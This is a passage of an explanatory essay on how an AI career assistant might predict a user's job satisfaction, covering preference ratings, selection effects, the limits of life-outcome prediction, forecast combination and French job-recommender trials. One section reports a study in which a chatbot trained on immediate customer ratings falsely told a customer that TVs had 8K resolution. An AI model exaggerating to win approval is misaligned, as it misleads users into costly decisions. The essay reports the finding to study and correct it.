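Kleinberg et al. suggest asking a small sample of users what they really want, working out how their answers relate to their behaviour, and using that relationship to interpret everyone else's behaviour. Researchers have since used the idea in a model for recommending jobs. No general correction exists, but partial ones can help. For example, search engines correct for people's tendency to click on the top result even when a lower one is better.

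### Ratings before and after the result

Asking people what they think avoids guessing from their behaviour, but they can only judge from what they know at the time. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell which plans will help them. They gave 126 participants maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by AI. Participants chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, then had to follow one of the two that the researchers picked at random. Across 300 questions and 4,388 attempts, the researchers worked out which plan in each pair had helped more, adjusting for how skilled its users were.

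The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4o did slightly better on maths, at 59%, and the same on trivia. Six reward models, which score answers during training, picked the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time.

Luck probably accounts for some of this. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers must have misidentified the more helpful plan in some pairs, which would push every score towards 50%. But in another of their comparisons, which doesn't have this weakness, users were about as fast and accurate with the plan they chose as with the one they rejected, so tailoring plans to each person's preferences wouldn't have helped either.

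Users tended to favour shorter plans, and appealing wording sometimes misled them. On a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, they preferred a plan for finding his "biggest box office hit" over one for finding his "major films". Five people searched for the first phrase and reached a page about *John Carter*, which was a flop.

Unlike choosing a career, these tasks had right answers and a three-minute limit. But participants found out within minutes how useful a plan was, and could have learned from that to judge plans better. Marta won't have had that practice when she judges an assistant's career advice, so her approval is weak evidence that the advice is good.

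Training an assistant on users' immediate approval can make its advice worse. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which a chatbot knows the features of three products and a customer has to ask about them. They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings they gave after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Another AI model played the customers during training. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the other told the truth.

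The researchers then tested both versions on 200 real people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what they paid. The regret rate came from asking buyers whether they would keep or return the item. Nobody could have told from the immediate ratings alone which chatbot was misleading its customers.

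A customer's first rating depends on what they expect from the product, so a chatbot can raise it by exaggerating. Hindsight works here because the simulation generates the result independently of what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to exaggerate even if the simulation is partly wrong. A wrong simulation could still teach a chatbot to recommend the wrong things.

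Participants learned within minutes whether a product met a requirement the researchers had given them, but Marta would need much longer to learn whether a job suited her. A company could ask her for a rating after two years, but by then it will probably have replaced the model that advised her. It could instead have an AI model predict how she would feel. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) gives some reason to distrust such predictions. Four language models that predicted people's life satisfaction gave too little weight to how free people felt, and their errors were larger for people with very low or very high income, health or freedom.

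### What a later rating can hide

Marta's records contain ratings from people who had done their jobs for two years, so they avoid most of these problems. But a job rating may omit the job's effects on the rest of a person's life. If evening meetings end a reporter's friendships, she may still rate the job highly but be less satisfied with her life. A question about life satisfaction would reflect that loss, but also her health, marriage and neighbours. If job satisfaction makes up a fifth of life satisfaction, a job she rates one point higher would raise her life satisfaction by only 0.2 points, which an assistant could easily miss.

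Objective results, such as salary or whether someone is still in the job, don't depend on how researchers word a question, but they show little about satisfaction unless someone knows the reasons behind them. A reporter may stay in a job she hates because of her mortgage, or leave one she loves for a better newspaper.

People's standards can also change. A communications officer may rate her job 8 because she enjoys it, or because she gave up hoping for a byline years ago. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wishes that people have adjusted to what they can get. Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose people rate a job by starting at 5, adding what it offers, and subtracting what they have come to expect. Someone who expects 3 and gets 5 will rate the job 7, while someone who expects 7 and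 gets 6 will rate theirs 4, even though it offers more.

A rating can be accurate even if the person's expectations have fallen. Someone who stops chasing bylines and discovers that she likes regular hours may have learned what suits her. An assistant that dismissed her 8 as mere adaptation could dismiss any inconvenient rating the same way. There is no reason to think that the dialysis patients discussed earlier were wrong about their good mood, but their mood didn't mean that they had nothing to gain from a transplant.

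People also don't seem to adapt to everything. In the survey data behind *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, those who felt freer were considerably more satisfied with their lives. This link should be weak if people fully got used to having few choices. However, how free someone feels may also depend on what they are used to. An assistant's developers could check whether the communications officers have lowered their standards by asking if they would take a reporting job offered to them tomorrow, since an 8 means something different when the person would leave at once.

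### When the happier people chose the worse job

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would show how former copywriters feel in the jobs they chose, not how Marta would feel in those jobs. A *selection effect* can make these very different. Suppose that some former copywriters get bored easily, which makes them less satisfied in any job, and that they are also more likely to become reporters. The following breakdown is invented, but it produces exactly the averages in Marta's records:

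| | Share of reporters | Their rating | Share of communications officers | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily bored | 70% | 5.0 | 10% | 4.4 |
| Not easily bored | 30% | 8.0 | 90% | 7.4 |
| Everyone | 100% | 5.9 | 100% | 7.1 |

Marta can expect to rate reporting 5.0 and communications 4.4 if she gets bored easily, or 8.0 and 7.4 if she doesn't. Reporting is 0.6 points better for her in both cases, yet communications officers are on average 1.2 points more satisfied than reporters, because nine in ten of them would be fairly happy in any job. An assistant that recommended the job with the more satisfied workers would therefore recommend communications, even though Marta can expect to be more satisfied as a reporter.

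To separate the effect of the job from the effect of who chose it, imagine that the communications officers had become reporters instead. Their average rating of reporting would have been 0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 7.7. The difference between the two averages then splits into two parts:

7.1 − 5.9 = (7.1 − 7.7) + (7.7 − 5.9) = −0.6 + 1.8

The −0.6 is the effect of communications work, compared with reporting, on the people who chose it. The 1.8 is how much more those people would have liked reporting than the actual reporters do. Marta needs the first number, but the records contain only the total, 1.2, because nobody observed the communications officers as reporters. Records of a million people would give the same misleading total more precisely.

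If the records included how easily people get bored, the assistant could compare people who get bored equally easily. Subtracting each person's usual rating, as collaborative filtering does, would also work in this example, since easily bored people rate both jobs 3 points lower. But the subtraction wouldn't help if people had chosen the job that suited them. Communications officers may be satisfied because they wanted predictable hours and a steady salary, and someone who has asked for a reporting job may want neither.

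Marta's request therefore helps an assistant choose whom to compare her with. The most relevant communications officers are those who also wanted to be reporters and couldn't get hired. With one offer for every thirty applications, there should be plenty of them, and an assistant could find them if the records include the jobs people applied for. The comparison still wouldn't be perfect, since the newspapers may have had good reasons for choosing the people they hired.

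### A trial of following an AI's advice

Researchers can avoid selection effects by assigning people to groups at random. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, led from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2,302 participants came from across Britain. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies.

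Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. People who had discussed their careers were somewhat less likely to follow it than those who had discussed their health. Even when the advice would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse, more than 60% followed it. Yet their well-being had not improved more than the control group's. The difference on a combined score from several questionnaires was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04.

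People who followed the advice gained 0.11 points more than people who didn't. The control group also had a gap, of 0.17 points, between those who followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies and those who didn't. A company that surveyed only its own users would see just the first gap and might conclude that its advice works. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Following almost any advice might also do people good, or some participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

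Giving the chatbot personal details about users raised the proportion who followed its advice from 74% to 78%. It also made users' later well-being slightly higher than that of users whose chatbot lacked these details, but not higher than the control group's.

The trial is good evidence that people's satisfaction with advice they followed doesn't prove the advice was good. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI advice can help someone like Marta. The benefits of a career change rarely appear within three weeks, and everybody in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether advice was better than no conversation. GPT-4o is also well behind current models and had no records of how similar people had fared.

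### How much of a life anyone can predict

Better records would not necessarily lead to accurate predictions for individuals. Researchers usually measure accuracy here with *R²*:

*R²* = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions / mean squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

An *R²* of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an *R²* of 0 means they are no better than predicting 5.9 for every former copywriter, as Marta's assistant does.

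Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, studied more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Their best method predicted life satisfaction with an *R²* of 0.13 to 0.14 from standard facts such as age, income, health and household, and 0.24 to 0.32 from nearly everything in the surveys, including personality and relationships in some countries. They consider about 0.30 the practical limit for survey data, which is roughly half of what anyone could hope to predict, given how much people's answers change when they are asked the same question twice. Adding more facts often improves predictions only slightly. In *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures using machine learning*, 37 facts about students explained 33.6% of the variation in their life satisfaction, and the best five explained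 31.2%.

An *R²* of 0.30 reduces the typical error by only 16% (√(1 − 0.30) = 0.84). If former copywriters' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and job satisfaction is as predictable as life satisfaction, the best model would typically be wrong by about 1.7 points, which is more than the 1.2-point difference between Marta's two jobs. These models also estimated people's satisfaction from their circumstances at about the same time, which is easier than predicting it two years ahead.

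As with the Finnish employment models, a model can be accurate overall but predict poorly for a smaller group. The model in *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) classified people with 93.8% accuracy, but scored 73% on a measure that weights small and large groups equally.

The best-known test of predicting lives several years ahead is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15. The best *R²* was about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship, and about 0.05 for the child's perseverance, eviction, and the main carer's job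 loss and job training. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. All the teams tended to predict poorly for the same families, those whose outcomes were far from average.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, because the original six might have been an unlucky selection. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median *R²* was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Household income was much more predictable, with an *R²* of 0.53. The complex models typically improved *R²* by just 0.01 over a model with a single variable.

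Outcomes that combined several questions were easier to predict than single answers, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02, probably because quirks in individual answers cancel out. Former copywriters' satisfaction might therefore be easier to predict if the records contained their ratings of the pay, hours, colleagues and work, as well as one overall score.

Researchers disagree about what such results show. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) argues that many outcomes will remain unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counters that the Challenge shows only that the data people typically have predict lives poorly, not that lives are inherently unpredictable. Neither view is a reason to trust Marta's own forecast over the records, since she is also unlikely to foresee a bullying editor or the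 newspaper's closure.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in the Netherlands in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents would have a child within three years. The competition tested the value of larger datasets and of asking people about their plans. Some models used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government records on the income, education, housing and family ties of nearly 6 million.

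The researchers scored the models with *F1*, which is high only if a model identifies most of the people who had a child and wrongly flags few others. The best model based on survey data scored 0.76, and the best one based on government records scored 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score. But when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had smaller errors.

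Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey models beat it. When the researchers removed the answer from two of the leading models, both did substantially worse, so the rest of the survey couldn't replace it. Adding predictions from the government records still raised the survey model's score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with data from both sources.

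So detailed records of millions of people were no substitute for asking each person what they wanted. But people have some control over whether they have a child, and much less over whether they enjoy a job once they start it. Marta's stated goal probably predicts whether she will apply to newspapers much better than it predicts how she will feel after two years of working at one.

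## Combining the two sources

Marta's assistant can use both her forecast and other people's ratings by predicting something in between. Forecasters in retail, energy and epidemiology often combine predictions this way. In *Forecast combinations* (2022), Wang, Hyndman and colleagues trace the idea's popularity to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who worked out how much weight to give each of two predictions.

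### Finding the best weight

Call the weight on Marta's own forecast *w*. The rest, 1 − *w*, goes to the average rating of the people who have done the job:

combined prediction = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × average rating

Suppose someone has corrected both sources for any tendency to be too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If *E* is the variance of the errors in Marta's forecast and *C* is the variance of the errors in the average rating, then

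mean squared error = *w*²*E* + (1 − *w*)²*C*

Giving her forecast more weight raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where these two effects cancel, which is where its slope, 2*wE* − 2(1 − *w*)*C*, equals zero. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = *C* / (*C* + *E*)

and the error at that weight is *E* × *C* / (*C* + *E*). This is *E* multiplied by a fraction below 1, and also *C* multiplied by a fraction below 1, so the combination predicts better than either source alone.

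In the earlier example, Marta's forecast was 12 points too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. That bias accounts for 144 of the forecast's mean squared error of 369, so removing it leaves 225. The table combines her corrected forecast with the average rating of ten strangers.

| | People differ moderately | People differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Error of own forecast, *E* | 225 | 225 |
| Error of ten strangers' average, *C* | 216 | 688 |
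| Best weight on own forecast | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Error with the best weight | 110 | 170 |
| Error with equal weights | 110 | 228 |

When people differ moderately, combining the sources halves the error. When they differ a lot, the strangers' error is three times Marta's, but giving them a quarter of the weight still cuts the error from 225 to 170. If nobody had corrected Marta's bias, 369 would replace *E*, and in the first column the best weight on her forecast would be 0.37 and the error 136.

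The weight can determine which job has the higher prediction. Suppose Marta's corrected forecasts are 75 for reporting and 65 for communications, while the records give 59 and 71. With a weight of 0.49 on her forecast, the predictions are about 67 for reporting and 68 for communications. With a weight of 0.75, they are 71 and 66.5. The one-point lead at a weight of 0.49 means very little, because a mean squared error of 110 corresponds to a typical error of about 10 points. In that case, an assistant should tell her that the two jobs are about equal.

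An equal-weight average of the two sources predicts better than the more accurate source alone as long as the other source's error variance is less than three times as large, since (*E* + *C*)/4 is below *E* only when *C* is below 3*E*. In the second column, *C* is just over 3*E*, so the average does slightly worse than Marta alone.

Wang and colleagues report that plain averages are also hard to beat in practice. One came third for yearly data in a large forecasting competition. Finding a better weight requires estimating *E* and *C* from past predictions, and the estimated weight can be further from the best weight than one half is, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). Nobody has any past forecasts by Marta about careers. Unless there is reason to think one source is several times worse than the other, the assistant might as well start from equal weights, though a weight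 that suits most people can work badly for an unusual person.

### When both sources make the same mistake

The formula assumes that Marta's errors are independent of the errors in the ratings. But if she based her forecast on the same reviews that the assistant averages, and the unhappiest reporters left without writing one, both sources will be too high for the same reason. Both will also be wrong in the same way if she has unusual tastes without knowing it, because both will describe someone more typical than she is.

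*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives the best weight for such cases. If *K* is the covariance of the errors (the average product of the two errors, once any bias is gone), then

*w* = (*C* − *K*) / (*C* + *E* − 2*K*)

Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5. When people differ moderately, the best weight hardly changes, but the combined error rises from 110 to 165. When people differ a lot, the best weight on Marta's forecast rises from 0.75 to 0.95, and the combined error rises from 170 to 223. Marta's forecast alone has an error of 225, so consulting the strangers barely helps.

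If the correlation in the second case were above about 0.57, the strangers would get a negative weight. The assistant would then predict that Marta will like a job less because other people liked it more. Negative weights can cancel errors that both sources share, but according to *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026), they can also be unstable. When there are few past predictions to work from, it is better to keep both weights at zero or above.

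*Forecasting with panel data* (2024) considers a similar choice between forecasts based on one individual's history and forecasts based on everyone's. Combining them helps most when their errors are about the same size and only weakly related. The pooled data add little when the individual's history is long enough. That may be nearly true of a MovieLens member who has rated 2,000 films, but Marta's history is much shorter because she has had only one career.

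### Asking another question

Adjusting the weight can improve a prediction only to a limited extent. A weight that differs from the best one by *d* adds *d*² × (*C* + *E*) to the error. When people differ moderately, changing the weight from 0.3 to the best value, 0.49, lowers the error from 126 to 110, while changing it from 0.5 to 0.49 lowers the error by less than a tenth of a point. More information can lower the error further because it reduces *E* or *C*.

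Suppose Marta's mood on the day the assistant asks accounts for 100 of the 225 in her error variance. Averaging her forecasts from four different days would reduce that 100 to 25, so *E* would fall to 150. If people differ moderately, the combined error would fall from 110 to 89.

Asking a question can also make the records more useful. Suppose people differ a lot, and half of the variation in their ratings is explained by their reasons for leaving marketing. If Marta says why she is leaving, the assistant can average the ratings of ten people who left for the same reason. That would halve *C* to 344 and reduce the combined error from 170 to 136. Averaging the ratings of a thousand people who left for various reasons, instead of ten, would reduce it only to 166.

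The assistant should ask Marta a question if her answer could change the decision. If reporting is 20 points ahead in both sources, a more precise prediction is of little use to her. If the two jobs score 67 and 68, almost anything relevant she says could decide between them.

The assistant could also give Marta the former copywriters' ratings and let her combine them with her own forecast. In Walsh and Ayton's kidney study, people who had a description of the illness moved their forecasts only about a fifth of the way towards the patients' reports. If Marta did the same, she would give her own forecast a weight of 0.8. Her error would then be 153 when people differ moderately, well above the 110 she could achieve. But it would be 172 when they differ a lot, close to the achievable 170. Discounting other people's experience therefore increases her error mainly when people are fairly alike.

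People often make poor use of an algorithm's advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16. In the paper's own online experiment, participants made 25 simulated hiring decisions with advice from one of several algorithms. The researchers designed the most successful algorithm on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without advice and any of the algorithms alone.

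Those participants were judging job applicants, not their own futures. Still, the result is a reason for Marta's assistant to focus on what she can't easily judge. If she says she has no idea how she would cope with evening work, other reporters' experience of it could help her a lot. She needs much less help predicting whether she would enjoy interviewing people, because she has done it for seven years.

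### A test with unemployed people

The German study of job seekers, caseworkers and a machine-learning model directly tests combining a person's own forecast with other people's outcomes. Van den Berg and colleagues asked 1,158 newly unemployed people to state their chance of finding a job within six months. Nearly half said 100%, and 66% of those people found a job. Overall, almost 80% put their chance above 50%, but only 53% found work. The model learned from the records of 29,130 people who became unemployed in the same regions a year earlier.

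| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Job seeker's own forecast | 63.0% |
| Model | 64.7% |
| Both combined | 66.2% |

The combined rule predicted a job only when the person and the model both did. Adding people's own forecasts also raised *R*², from 0.084 to 0.130 with yes-or-no predictions and from 0.134 to 0.174 with the stated percentages and the model's probabilities. The forecasts helped even though people were too optimistic on average. Correcting only the optimism, by requiring a higher stated chance before counting an answer as a yes, brought their accuracy to at most 64.8%.

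The improvement from combining was small partly because the two sources were often wrong about the same people. They made the same prediction for 69% of people. Given how accurate each was, both must have been wrong for about 21% of people, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The researchers derived the combined rule from the same people they tested it on, so it might be less accurate for others.

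### The French experiments

In the examples so far, both sources predict the same thing. But Bied and colleagues tested two recommenders with France's public employment service, one that predicted how well a vacancy matched what a person had asked for and another that predicted how likely the person was to get the job.

The first recommender used the criteria that people state when they register as unemployed. It scored every vacancy from 0 to 1 on each of ten criteria and took a weighted average. Occupation and skills each had a weight of 0.332, location 0.1 and the lowest acceptable wage 0.066. The score also covered things employers wanted, such as a diploma or a driving licence, so it didn't measure only what job seekers wanted.

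The second recommender drew on records of 75,744 hires in 2019. A neural network learned from 66,914 of them to score the job each person got above vacancies that hadn't led to a hire. When the researchers tested it on the remaining hires, the job the person got was among the network's top 100 vacancies for them about 57.5% of the time. Ranking vacancies by the stated criteria put that job in the top 100 only about 5% of the time, and less than 20% of the time even after the researchers chose the weights that best predicted hires.

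The researchers ranked 18,873 vacancies for job seekers in transport and logistics, once by the job seekers' stated criteria and once with the network, and the two lists were very different. On average, the network's top vacancy for a person ranked 2,027th by the stated criteria, and the top vacancy by the stated criteria ranked 4,403rd in the network's list.

In March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in south-eastern France, and 18,947 took part. Each participant saw ten vacancies from one of five recommenders, assigned at random, and gave the first two a score out of 10. Three of the recommenders combined the two sources. They started from a shortlist, kept the quarter, half or three quarters with the best hiring scores, and ranked those by the stated criteria. The table shows how each recommender differed from the one based on stated criteria alone. Clicks and applications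 are per 1,000 vacancies shown.

| Recommender, 2022 | Rating | Clicks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring records | +0.15 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| Mix, best quarter | +0.21 | +4.3 | +0.5 |
| Mix, best half | +0.24 | +6.4 | +0.7 |
| Mix, best three quarters | +0.10 | +1.8 | +0.4 |

The mix that kept the best half had the highest ratings and the most clicks. It clearly did better than the stated criteria on both, but its lead over the hiring records was small enough to be due to chance. None of the recommenders had a clear effect on applications, and the researchers saw only three hires from the recommended vacancies, too few to compare.

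They then built new recommenders for a second experiment in June 2023, in which 30,973 of the 150,000 people invited took part. One learned which vacancies people apply for. Another, which the table calls "combined", predicted hires but also used predicted applications and how well each vacancy matched the person's criteria. A third mixed the combined recommender's ranking with the stated criteria. The researchers also included a second hiring model that used a different machine-learning method. The figures are again differences from the stated criteria, with hires counted per 10,000 vacancies shown.

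| Recommender, 2023 | Rating | Clicks | Applications | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring records | +0.30 | +7.5 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Second hiring model | +0.40 | +10.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| Applications | +0.80 | +12.8 | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| Combined | +0.64 | +11.7 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Combined, mixed with criteria | +0.58 | +11.4 | +2.2 | +1.1 |

People gave the lowest ratings to the vacancies that best matched what they had said they wanted. They preferred those that a computer had selected using data on what other people applied for. This is weaker evidence for relying on data about similar users than it first appears, because officials had set the weights for the stated criteria, the matching was crude, and a registration form captures much less than a conversation with an assistant could. The hiring network also had access to people's stated requirements, such as location, hours and wage, so the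 comparison wasn't purely between what people said they wanted and what others did.

The differences in hires are too uncertain to rank the recommenders, because there were roughly 30 hires from about 310,000 recommendations. Even the largest difference, about one extra hire per 10,000 vacancies, was on the border of what chance could explain.

### What a vacancy is worth to someone

Neither clicks nor applications show which list helped people most, which is the inversion problem. Bied and colleagues therefore modelled the decision to apply. Applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant, so a job that is hard to get has to be more attractive to be worth an application. The *surplus* is how far a job's attractiveness exceeds the minimum that makes applying worthwhile, and someone applies if it is positive.

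Part of the surplus depends on personal tastes that the researchers couldn't observe, so they treated it as random. If the observable part is *Δ* and the random part follows a logistic distribution, the chance of applying is

*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*))

The average surplus, counting zero whenever the person doesn't apply, is log(1 + e^*Δ*), which equals −log(1 − *a*). (The logarithms are natural ones.) A person receives this surplus only if the employer hires them. If *p* is the chance of being hired after applying, the value of showing them the vacancy is therefore

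welfare score = *p* × −log(1 − *a*)

Take one reporting vacancy and one communications vacancy, with the hiring rates from Marta's records and invented chances that she would apply.

| | Reporting | Communications |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being hired after applying, *p* | 1/30 | 1/9 |
| Chance of applying, *a* | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of applying and being hired, *p* × *a* | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Average surplus, −log(1 − *a*) | 0.92 | 0.22 |
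| Welfare score | 0.031 | 0.025 |

A recommender that ranked vacancies by the chance of a hire would put communications first. The welfare score is higher for reporting, because Marta's keenness to apply suggests that she would gain much more from getting that job. But if her chance of applying for the communications job were 0.3, its score would be 0.040 and that job would rank first, though she would still be twice as likely to apply for the reporting job. Ranking by hires alone or by applications alone can therefore give the wrong order.

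The experiments support part of this model. Across both, people were more likely to apply for a vacancy if it matched their criteria better, and also if they had a better chance of getting it.

The researchers then used data from the second experiment to estimate *p* and *a* and to score each recommender. Per 10,000 vacancies shown, the average score was 0.32 for the stated criteria, 0.85 for the hiring records, 1.12 for the applications recommender and 1.22 for the combined one. Choosing the vacancies with the highest welfare scores would have scored 1.35, the maximum. The combined recommender reached about 90% of that, and the stated criteria about 24%.

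These scores are much weaker evidence than the clicks and applications. People applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw, and when *a* is that small, −log(1 − *a*) is almost equal to *a*. The welfare score was therefore nearly the same as the predicted chance of a hire. By that measure, the combined recommender should have led to almost four times as many hires as the stated criteria, but in the experiment the two led to hires at practically the same rate. With so few hires this may be bad luck, but the experiment didn't confirm the combined recommender's high score.

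The experiments also lacked a control group that received no recommendations, so they can show which list people responded to best, but not whether any list left them better off than searching on their own. Only about a fifth of those invited took part. The researchers also did not model what would happen if a recommender sent hundreds of people to the same vacancy, which would reduce each person's chance of getting it.

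For Marta, the most important limitation is that nobody asked the people who were hired how they liked their jobs. The model estimates a job's value from people's willingness to apply, so it relies on what they expect when they apply. If Marta overestimates how much she would enjoy reporting, her eagerness will raise the job's welfare score. The model also assumes that people know their chances of being hired, but the German job seekers were far too optimistic about theirs.

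### Means and ends

The French model suggests that outcome data best show whether a step will succeed, while the person's own preferences show what success would be worth. Marta can't work out by introspection how often newspapers hire people from marketing. The records of several thousand applicants can help her estimate that, but no number of records can show how much she wants a byline.

An assistant has to multiply the two kinds of information rather than average them. Suppose it gave each vacancy two scores from 0 to 1, one for how likely Marta was to get the job and one for how much she wanted it. A job she would certainly get but didn't want at all would average 0.5, which might rank it above a job she badly wanted but had little chance of getting. Multiplying the scores would give the unwanted job 0, because getting it wouldn't benefit her.

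Multiplying also shows how much better the less likely job would have to be. Leaving aside the effort and expense of applying, a one-in-thirty chance of a reporting job is worth as much as a one-in-nine chance of a communications job if reporting would improve Marta's life 3.3 times as much. If communications work would be 10 points better than her present job, reporting would have to be 33 points better. The 3.3 comes from the records, but Marta has to judge whether reporting would improve her life that much more.

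She can also improve her chance of getting an offer by sending more applications. If each one had an independent one-in-thirty chance, 30 applications would give her a 64% chance of at least one offer, and 60 would give her 87%. The real figures are probably lower, because editors who reject her may all do so for the same reason. An assistant that drafts applications reduces the effort each one takes, which makes it more reasonable to apply despite the low odds. But if every applicant has such an assistant, newspapers will receive more applications for the same number of jobs, and each application's chance will fall below one in thirty.

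Each source can also help with the estimate assigned to the other. Marta may know that an editor has promised her a job, and the German job seekers' forecasts improved on the model's. The former copywriters' ratings are evidence of how satisfying each job would be. The assistant may therefore have to combine the sources once to estimate her chance of an offer and again to estimate her satisfaction, before multiplying the two estimates.

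If Marta wants to report on council meetings for her town's sake rather than her own satisfaction, the estimate based on how similar users fared doesn't apply, and only she can say how much the job is worth.

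## People whose preferences are unusual

The weight that works best on average can work badly for someone far from the average. When people differ moderately, giving Marta's corrected forecast a weight of 0.49 and ten reporters' average rating the other 0.51 cuts the error from 225 to 110. But 110 is an average over everyone who might be in her position. If her own rating of the job would be *D* points from the population's mean, her error is

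mean squared error = 0.49² × 225 + 0.51² × (*D*² + 20)

The 20 is there because ten people's ratings only estimate the mean.

| Distance from the mean, *D* | Own forecast alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 59 |
| 14 | 225 | 110 |
| 25 | 225 | 222 |
| 35 | 225 | 378 |

If Marta's rating is more than about 25 points from the average, she would do better with her own forecast alone, assuming that unusual people forecast their own reactions as well as everyone else does. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 7% of people are that far from the average, and about one in 80 is at least 35 points from it. A company that checked only the average error would see it fall by half and wouldn't notice that these people did worse.

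The prediction for an outlier is also consistently too close to the mean. If the mean rating of reporting is 59 and Marta would rate it 94, the combination will predict about 76.

### How much history it takes

An assistant could avoid this problem by averaging over only the people who share Marta's tastes, but it has to find them first. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, studied how many ratings that takes. They randomly divided 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes into communities of 250, about as many people as anyone can know well. In each simulation, a strategy could compare a person with the rest of the community on between 5 and 75 jokes. It was then used to predict which of two other jokes the person found funnier.

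An earlier version of the study, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog's *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn* (2015), gives each strategy's average accuracy when it could use 90 jokes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Strategy | How it predicts a person's rating | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar options | From the person's own ratings of similar jokes | 65% |
| Clique | Average of the ten most similar people | 64% |
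| Similarity-weighted crowd | Everyone, weighted by similarity | 64% |
| Similar crowd | Average of everyone above a minimum similarity | 63% |
| Whole crowd | Average of everyone | 62% |
| Doppelgänger | Copies the most similar person | 59% |
| Random other | Copies anyone | 54% |

Even with 90 ratings from each person, using the ratings of similar people improved on the plain average by only about two percentage points. Using only the most similar person's ratings did worse than the average, because one person's apparent similarity is partly luck.

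When people had rated few jokes, looking for similar people did more harm than good. In the later study, the clique and the similarity-weighted crowd did better than the whole crowd only after about 15 ratings. One of the two simplest averages, the whole crowd or the similar crowd, was best for more than four fifths of people with the fewest ratings, but for only a tenth with 75.

Real records have gaps, so the researchers also deleted half of the ratings at random. The similarity-weighted crowd then needed about 30 jokes to outperform the whole crowd, and the clique needed about 50. Adding more people to compare with helped much less than adding more ratings from each person. With all 14,000 people available instead of 250, the similarity-weighted crowd still needed 10 to 15 jokes.

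These figures combine people with very different results. For those with the most mainstream tastes, following the whole crowd gave the right answer more than 70% of the time, and some of them never gained from a more selective strategy. For people whose ratings tended to be the opposite of everyone else's, following the whole crowd was worse than guessing. They gained the most from finding similar people, and the clique was their best strategy even after only a few jokes.

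For unusual people, accuracy also depends on whether they have close matches. Among people who agreed equally little with the crowd, accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher for those who agreed strongly with some people and disagreed strongly with others. Every strategy performed at about chance for one very idiosyncratic person who had no close matches.

New users with unusual tastes most need predictions based on similar people, but until they have a history, a recommender gives them the average, which may be worse than no prediction. With jokes, they can soon fix this by rating a few more. Marta can't do the same with careers because she has had only one. People's tastes in jobs may also be more or less alike than their tastes in jokes, and the 14,000 were the fifth of the site's users who rated everything.

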